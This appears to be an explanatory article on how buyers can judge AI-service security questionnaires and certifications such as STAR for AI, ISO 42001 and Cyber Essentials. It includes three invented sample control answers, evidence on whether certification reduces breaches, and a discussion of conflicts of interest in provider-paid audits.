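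The ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates are "partner entries", which other organisations issue and maintain. A company can appear in the registry with only one of these. For example, Cloud Security Alliance (2025) reported in October that Anthropic and Sierra had posted ISO 42001 certificates, which did not by themselves give either company a STAR for AI level.

An answer of "not applicable" needs a reason, and relying on a supplier is not a good one. When a company relies on a supplier, the answer should name the supplier as the owner and explain how the company checks the supplier's work.

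Few buyers have time to study 320 answers. The legal department could read roughly 20 closely, starting with the controls that protect its contracts, and skim the rest.

### Three sample answers

The contract-review company might give the following answers. All three are invented.

On checksums (MDS-08):

> Yes, with a minor gap. The company shares this control with its model host, which calculates a checksum for every approved version. The release script blocks any version without a checksum, and a daily job checks the file in use against its checksum. In the first half of 2026, one version went live without a checksum, and an engineer replaced another version without approval. The company added the block and the daily check in August. A second-person approval step for replacements is due by 31 January 2027. Release logs, comparison logs and the audit finding are available under a confidentiality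 agreement.

This answer is strong partly because it is detailed enough for a buyer to check and disagree with. The legal department could choose three dates, including a public holiday, and ask for the comparison logs. It should also question the word "minor", because an engineer who can still replace a model alone could do serious damage, and the company has missed the August deadline its auditor set.

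On input checks (AIS-09):

> Yes. The application provider owns this control. The company follows industry best practice and has robust measures to validate inputs in line with its security policy. Evidence: Information Security Policy.

This answer has all four parts but almost no useful detail. Its only evidence is a policy, and changing "validate inputs" to "protect backups" would make it fit a different control just as well. The company may have an excellent filter but have described it poorly, so before rejecting the service, the legal department should ask which inputs the filter examines, whether they include retrieved clauses, what happens when it finds an attack, and when someone last tried to get past it.

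On input logs (LOG-15):

> Yes. The company shares this control with its customers. The service provides comprehensive logging, and customers are responsible for enabling, retaining and monitoring logs according to their own requirements.

Here "yes" means that the feature exists, but the customer has to configure it. A legal department that never opens the settings page may have no logs. It also can't record the passages that the service retrieves and adds to each request unless the service makes them available. The buyer should ask whether logging is on by default, which text it includes, how long the service keeps the logs and whether they cost extra.

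Giving a duty to the customer can be reasonable. For example, only the legal department knows when one of its lawyers leaves, so it has to tell the service to close the account. The answer on logging is a problem because the customer may not know about the assigned task or be able to do it. If the legal department accepts the task, it should add it to its own list of controls.

### Are certified organisations safer?

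Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme backed by the UK government, covers five basic technical protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and malware protection. The government reports that organisations with these controls in place make 92% fewer cyber-insurance claims.

This doesn't mean that getting the certificate prevents 92% of claims, because careful firms are more likely to seek one. Suppose 2% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms have a breach each year, and the certificate has no effect. If 80% of certified firms and 20% of uncertified firms are careful, 3.6% of certified firms and 8.4% of uncertified firms will have a breach. Certified firms would then have a breach rate 57% lower, only because more of them are careful.

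A difference of 92% is harder to explain this way. Even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, the careless firms would need a claim rate at least 12.5 times as high as the careful ones. The size of the difference suggests that the controls account for some of it, although a gap that large is possible without them, especially if the groups also differ in size, industry or willingness to claim.

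*Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (2019) provides more direct evidence. Jose Such and colleagues assessed the Cyber Essentials controls against 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit remotely with widely available tools. The controls fully or partly mitigated nearly all of them. Because the study examines the controls rather than certified firms, its results aren't skewed by careful firms choosing certification. It doesn't show how consistently firms maintain the controls after the assessment.

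A better test of certification would follow firms that had to get a certificate to keep a contract, as the UK government requires of some suppliers. Researchers could compare these firms' claims before and after certification with those of similar firms that didn't face the requirement. Because the certified firms did not volunteer, a fall in their claims would be stronger evidence that certification helped.

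The evidence about breaches is weaker for ISO 27001 and SOC 2. A company chooses the scope of its ISO 27001 system, and a SOC 2 report tests controls that the company designed, so two certified companies may share few safeguards. Breach counts are also misleading because a company with good monitoring discovers intrusions that a careless company never notices. The certification body HITRUST reported that 99.41% of the environments it had certified had no reported breach in 2024. Without a rate for similar uncertified environments, that figure doesn't show how much certification helped.

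Certificates can also attract untrustworthy firms. Benjamin Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), found that websites with a seal from the privacy certifier TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. Edelman blamed lax checks, since a seal that is easy to get is especially valuable to an untrustworthy site. Level 1 of STAR for AI is the most exposed to this problem because a provider can qualify without anyone inspecting its service.

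STAR for AI is too new for a useful comparison of breach rates. If three companies each had a 5% chance of a breach in a year, there would be an 86% chance that none of them had one, even if Level 2 made no difference. The Cyber Essentials result doesn't transfer easily, because that scheme checks a short list of specific protections rather than broad control objectives.

### When the assessed company pays

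The provider chooses and pays its auditor, who may lose the client after a critical report. The provider also pays the Cloud Security Alliance, which lists its prices in *Submit to the STAR Registry*. A company with 20 employees pays €1,200 for a STAR certificate or $1,300 for an attestation, in addition to the auditor's fees. The largest companies pay €12,000 or $13,300. This money funds the STAR programme, so the Alliance gains financially when more companies qualify.

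Valid-AI-ted costs $595 for up to ten attempts in a year, whether or not the provider passes, so the Alliance doesn't earn more by passing a provider. Corporate members use the service for free. Zendesk's listing includes a trustmark that the Alliance reserves for corporate members, so the Alliance scored the questionnaire of a company that helps fund it. Using the same software for everyone limits favouritism, but the Alliance still sets the pass mark, and a very strict one could discourage companies from applying.

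The usual defence of provider-funded audits is that if 200 buyers each commissioned an audit of the same provider, they would repeat most of the work, and many small buyers couldn't afford one. Auditors also risk their reputation and accreditation if they approve bad controls.

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO 42001. It builds on a general standard that includes rules on impartiality. Britain's BSI, which is unrelated to the German office with the same initials, expects ISO/IEC 42006 to strengthen trust and consistency. BSI benefits from that trust because it audits AI management systems itself. Competence requirements help against auditors who don't understand AI, but they do less about auditors who understand a problem and prefer not to report it.

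*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment which suggests that how auditors are paid affects how truthfully they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

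The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment system. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than repeating a year of access reviews. Even so, the Alliance could try something similar. It already collects fees from the companies in its registry, and could use part of them to assign auditors and have a second firm repeat a few tests. Audits would probably become more expensive, and companies would have less choice of auditor.

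Until then, buyers can do some of the rechecking themselves. A legal department can ask who chose the auditor, how many days the auditor spent on the AICM controls and which exceptions the report lists. If an auditor tested more than 200 controls and found no exceptions, the buyer should look closely at the sample sizes. A buyer with a right to audit could also repeat the tests on two or three important controls.
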